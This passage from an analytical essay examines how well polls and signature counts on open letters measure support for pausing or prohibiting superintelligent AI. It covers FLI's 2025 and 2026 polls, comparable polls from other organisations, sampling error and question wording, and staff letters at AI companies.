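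The Future of Life Institute's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), puts the share who said "never" at 30 percent, so roughly 34 percent wanted proof first. 16 percent accepted development under current conditions, and the rest were ambivalent or unsure.

Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI. It mentioned planning that can "outmaneuver human organizations" and said that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. It also said that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. The description is reasonably balanced, but most Americans have never read anything like it. The 64 percent figure therefore estimates what the public would think after a short briefing, which may differ from what it thought at the time.

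Some respondents also seem to have supported whatever approach the firm asked about. The survey asked about several approaches to AI separately. It found that 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe, so at least 37 percent must have supported both. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, though heavy regulation was that group's most popular option.

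FLI slightly overstated the results when it promoted the statement. In Hardin's launch release, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5 percent who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so it also includes people who had no opinion and about 11 percent who would have left superhuman AI to normal business processes.

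The Future of Life Institute's next poll, *New Poll* (2026), came closer to the text of the statement. It surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. Of these, 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely. Another 9 percent disagreed, and 22 percent did neither.

In the February poll, people chose between two opposing statements on broader questions, but they rated their agreement with the prohibition without being given a counterargument. That format tends to raise agreement, yet the prohibition got the lowest agreement of all the principles in FLI's summary. The highest was 85 percent, for humans having the authority to override AI systems.

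Sampling error alone could produce the apparent rise from 64 to 69 percent between the two polls. The October poll had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, meaning that if the firm repeated the poll many times with new random samples, about 19 in 20 results would fall within 2.2 points of what it would get by asking every adult. The February poll's margin was 4.7 points. The margin on the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(2.2² + 4.7²), or about 5.2 points, which is larger than the 5-point rise. The polls also asked different questions of different populations.

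The February margin is large for a poll of its size, since a simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1 points. The difference probably comes from weighting, in which pollsters count some answers more heavily to make the sample resemble the electorate. FLI's poll also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, such as questions about politicians who don't exist. After weighting, the 1,004 answers carried about as much information as 435 from a simple random sample. The October margin of 2.2 points assumes a simple random sample of 2,000 people. Bryson Gillette weighted that sample too, so the true margin was probably wider.

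### Polls by other organisations

FLI paid for both polls and was campaigning on the results, but pollsters with no stake in the campaign found the same thing on the general question of speed. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent said too slowly. Democrats (76 percent) were more likely than Republicans (54 percent) to say it was developing too quickly.

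Other polls had similar results earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent held that view in February, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 60 percent of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast.

The AP-NORC figure matches FLI's 64 percent by coincidence. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a ban on any part of it.

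*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) is a better comparison. It reports a poll of 1,509 adults that the survey company Verasight ran at its own expense shortly before FLI's. Verasight asked about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. About 67 percent were in favour and 16 percent against. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and mentioned no experts who disagreed, which may have made respondents more likely to support it.

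Poll wording can affect measured support for a pause. In April 2023, within a week of the pause letter's release, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter asking for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 69 percent and opposition 13 percent. When YouGov later asked the question without the introduction, support was 58 percent. In a survey with more neutral wording, it was 51 percent.

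With over 20,000 respondents, sampling error was less than one point, but rewording the question changed support by as much as 18 points. Interviewing more people reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the bias from a leading question.

In a nationally representative survey on AI and morality, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 63 percent of American adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023. The survey predates FLI's October 2025 poll, which FLI described as, to its knowledge, the first large public survey on the development of superintelligence.

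| Poll | Date | What it asked about | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | April 2023 | A six-month pause on some AI development, after a mention of 1,000 technology leaders | 69% |
| Anthis and colleagues | 2023 | A ban on smarter-than-human AI | 63% |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans, until stronger regulation | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | 64% |
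| Future of Life Institute | February 2026 | Prohibiting superintelligence until conditions are met | 69% |

These poll questions differ too much to show a small change in support, but they can rule out a very large one. The statement's lower signature total is 2.24 times the pause letter's. If American support had grown by that factor to reach 64 to 69 percent, it would have been about 30 percent in 2023. Every 2023 poll on a pause or a ban mentioned here found at least 51 percent support.

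Polls also show that both campaigns reached only a small share of their potential supporters. The United States has around 270 million adults, and 64 percent of them is about 170 million, nearly 1,300 times the statement's highest signature count.

### One question asked in several years

To measure a change in support properly, pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question in the same way in both 2023 and 2026. No pollster seems to have published such a series on a pause or a ban. The closest series are about AI in general.

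Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has the best alternative measure. In 2023, 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. That share fell to 31 percent in 2025 and rose to 39 percent in 2026. So this kind of worry became less common between 2023 and 2025, while FLI's signature total more than doubled from the pause letter to the superintelligence statement.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the nine-point fall. Even if Gallup had interviewed only 1,000 people each time and weighting had halved the effective sample size, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points.

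The question is only loosely related to FLI's demands, though. In 2026, 52 percent told Gallup that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, but many of them may still want a ban on superintelligence. In a separate 2025 poll, Gallup asked people whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, or to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Nine percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure, which leaves about 80 percent for the rules. I find this question more informative than most because people had to weigh safety against speed, but Gallup's report has no comparable figure for 2023.

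Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. But the second poll came five months after the statement's launch, so it is unclear how much of the rise happened early enough to affect the first weeks of signing.

Some evidence also suggests that the share of people who think AI development is too fast has grown since 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which uses data from the survey by Anthis and colleagues, reports that 49 percent held this view in 2023, 14 points below Pew's figure for 2026. The two surveys had similar shares of people who were unsure, and the gap is large enough that some of it probably reflects a real change in opinion.

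Comparing different pollsters' questions can't establish how much opinion has changed, and even one pollster's results can vary within weeks. In a poll of 9–11 May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of respondents thought AI was advancing too fast. When it asked a similar question three weeks later, the results were 71 percent of Democrats, 59 percent of independents and 66 percent of Republicans, which implies an overall figure of around 65 percent.

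### Matching names across the two lists

Polls that question different people each time can't show who changed their mind. Comparing the two signature lists could at least show who signed both.

A researcher would start with verified names only, because a prankster's entry isn't evidence of the named person's support. The researcher would then remove duplicates within each list and match people across lists by more than their names, since many people share a name and others change jobs or add a middle initial. Shorter lists contain duplicates too. The list of organisations endorsing the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles published in March 2026, includes AI Safety UAE and Acid Ranger LLC twice each.

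After that, it is simple to count the people who signed both texts, only the pause letter or only the superintelligence statement. The difficult part is finding the people who signed neither despite having the chance, which requires a record of whom FLI asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FLI invited the same 500 professors both times:

| | Signed in 2025 | Did not sign in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
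| Signed in 2023 | 180 | 60 |
| Did not sign in 2023 | 120 | 140 |

In the table, the number of signers rose from 240 to 300 because 120 professors joined and 60 dropped out. This would be much better evidence of a change in support than the raw totals, because everyone in the table had the chance to sign both times. If FLI had invited those 120 professors only in 2025, they would look like new supporters even though nobody had asked them before.

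Even a perfect match wouldn't separate a change of opinion from a preference for one text, as in Zvi Mowshowitz's case.

A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Yoshua Bengio signed both texts, so it is fair to say he backed FLI's demands twice. Elon Musk signed only the first. Harrison Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, listed him among the notable people missing from the 2025 statement, along with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Musk was by then running his own AI company, xAI, so Tegmark's letter to the heads of American AI developers presumably reached him. His absence doesn't show whether he objected to the wording, thought a ban unworkable, didn't want to restrict his own company or never read the letter.

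Counting absence as opposition can be misleading. Amodei did not sign the superintelligence statement, but nine months after its release he signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. Dean Ball, who had publicly criticised the statement and had since joined OpenAI, also signed the letter. Ball's opposition to the 2025 text did not mean that he opposed any preparation for a slowdown.

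Nobody appears to have published a systematic match of FLI's two lists. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares several AI statements and notes that the signatories "differed along with the ideas expressed", but it discusses only a few prominent people. FLI could compare the lists far better, because it knows whom it invited and presumably still has many signers' email addresses, which are much easier to match than names.

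### Letters from a company's staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. About 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Although the letter wasn't about slowing AI, it is a good example of a signature list from a group of known size, so the share who signed can be calculated (about 91 percent).

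A denominator also makes it possible to compare groups. An OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, had nine authors who were still at the company, and only five had signed. If each had been as likely to sign as the average employee, five or fewer would have signed less than 1% of the time. But anyone who checks enough small groups will find an unusual one by chance, so this isn't strong evidence of disagreement on the team.

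The 91 percent figure may well overstate how many people felt strongly. Some of the 700 signers probably signed because it was easier than explaining why they hadn't. Colleagues could work out who had refused, and each new signature made the remaining absences more noticeable. A person who held out was one of 385 when half the staff had signed, but one of only about 70 by the end. Many employees also owned a stake in the company and would have lost money if it had collapsed.

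"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that Amodei and Ball signed, is a closer match for FLI's campaigns. It came out on 28 July 2026 with support from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

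The Next Web gave the launch-day count in its headline, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison was quoting 1,324. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list, saved on the first day. Of its 1,134 entries, 867 have names and 267, or 24 percent, give only an employer.

It is unclear how the organisers checked that signers worked where they said they did. A confirmation link sent to a work address would be the obvious method. The organisers had some contact with individual signers. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed under his real name and the organisers had decided his pseudonym was "cooler". Many of the best-known signers are easy to confirm. Several made public statements, and Anthropic announced that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Outsiders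 cannot check the 267 anonymous entries.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff that had signed by the evening of the launch. Trask divided the number of times each company's name appeared on the letter's web page by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers in the saved copy | Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share, using Trask's count |
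| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn relies on what people write about themselves, so it can include former staff and miss people without a profile. Searching for a company's name can also count one person twice, because some entries read "Google DeepMind, Google". Trask's slightly higher counts could come from this double counting or from people who signed later in the day.

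The Google row has a worse problem, because its denominator seems to be the staff of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, while the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business. Google as a whole has well over 100,000 employees, so the share could be under 0.2 percent. The Anthropic figure is the most believable because the whole company works on AI. If LinkedIn overstated Anthropic's staff by a quarter, the true share would still be about 12 percent.

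Support can look very different as a count and as a share of employees. About 700 OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter, and 350 had signed this one by the first evening. The count halved, but the share fell from 91 percent to 3.3 percent because the company had grown so much. The fall in share doesn't measure concern about AI, since the 2023 letter was about who should run the company and this one had been public for less than a day.

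Pressure probably worked differently here, because when only 3 or even 10 percent sign, a missing name attracts no attention. Few people can have signed just to avoid standing out, but some may have wanted to please their employers. Amodei's name was near the top of the list, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Almost half the signers on the first day came from Anthropic, which may mean that its staff worry more about the pace of AI, or that signing is easier when their boss already has.

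The anonymous option reduces the pressure both to sign and not to sign. Employees who fear their managers can sign without giving a name, and those who would rather not sign can let their colleagues assume they signed anonymously. A secret ballot at each company would be better and would also count the people who disagree, but the companies would have to supply their staff lists.
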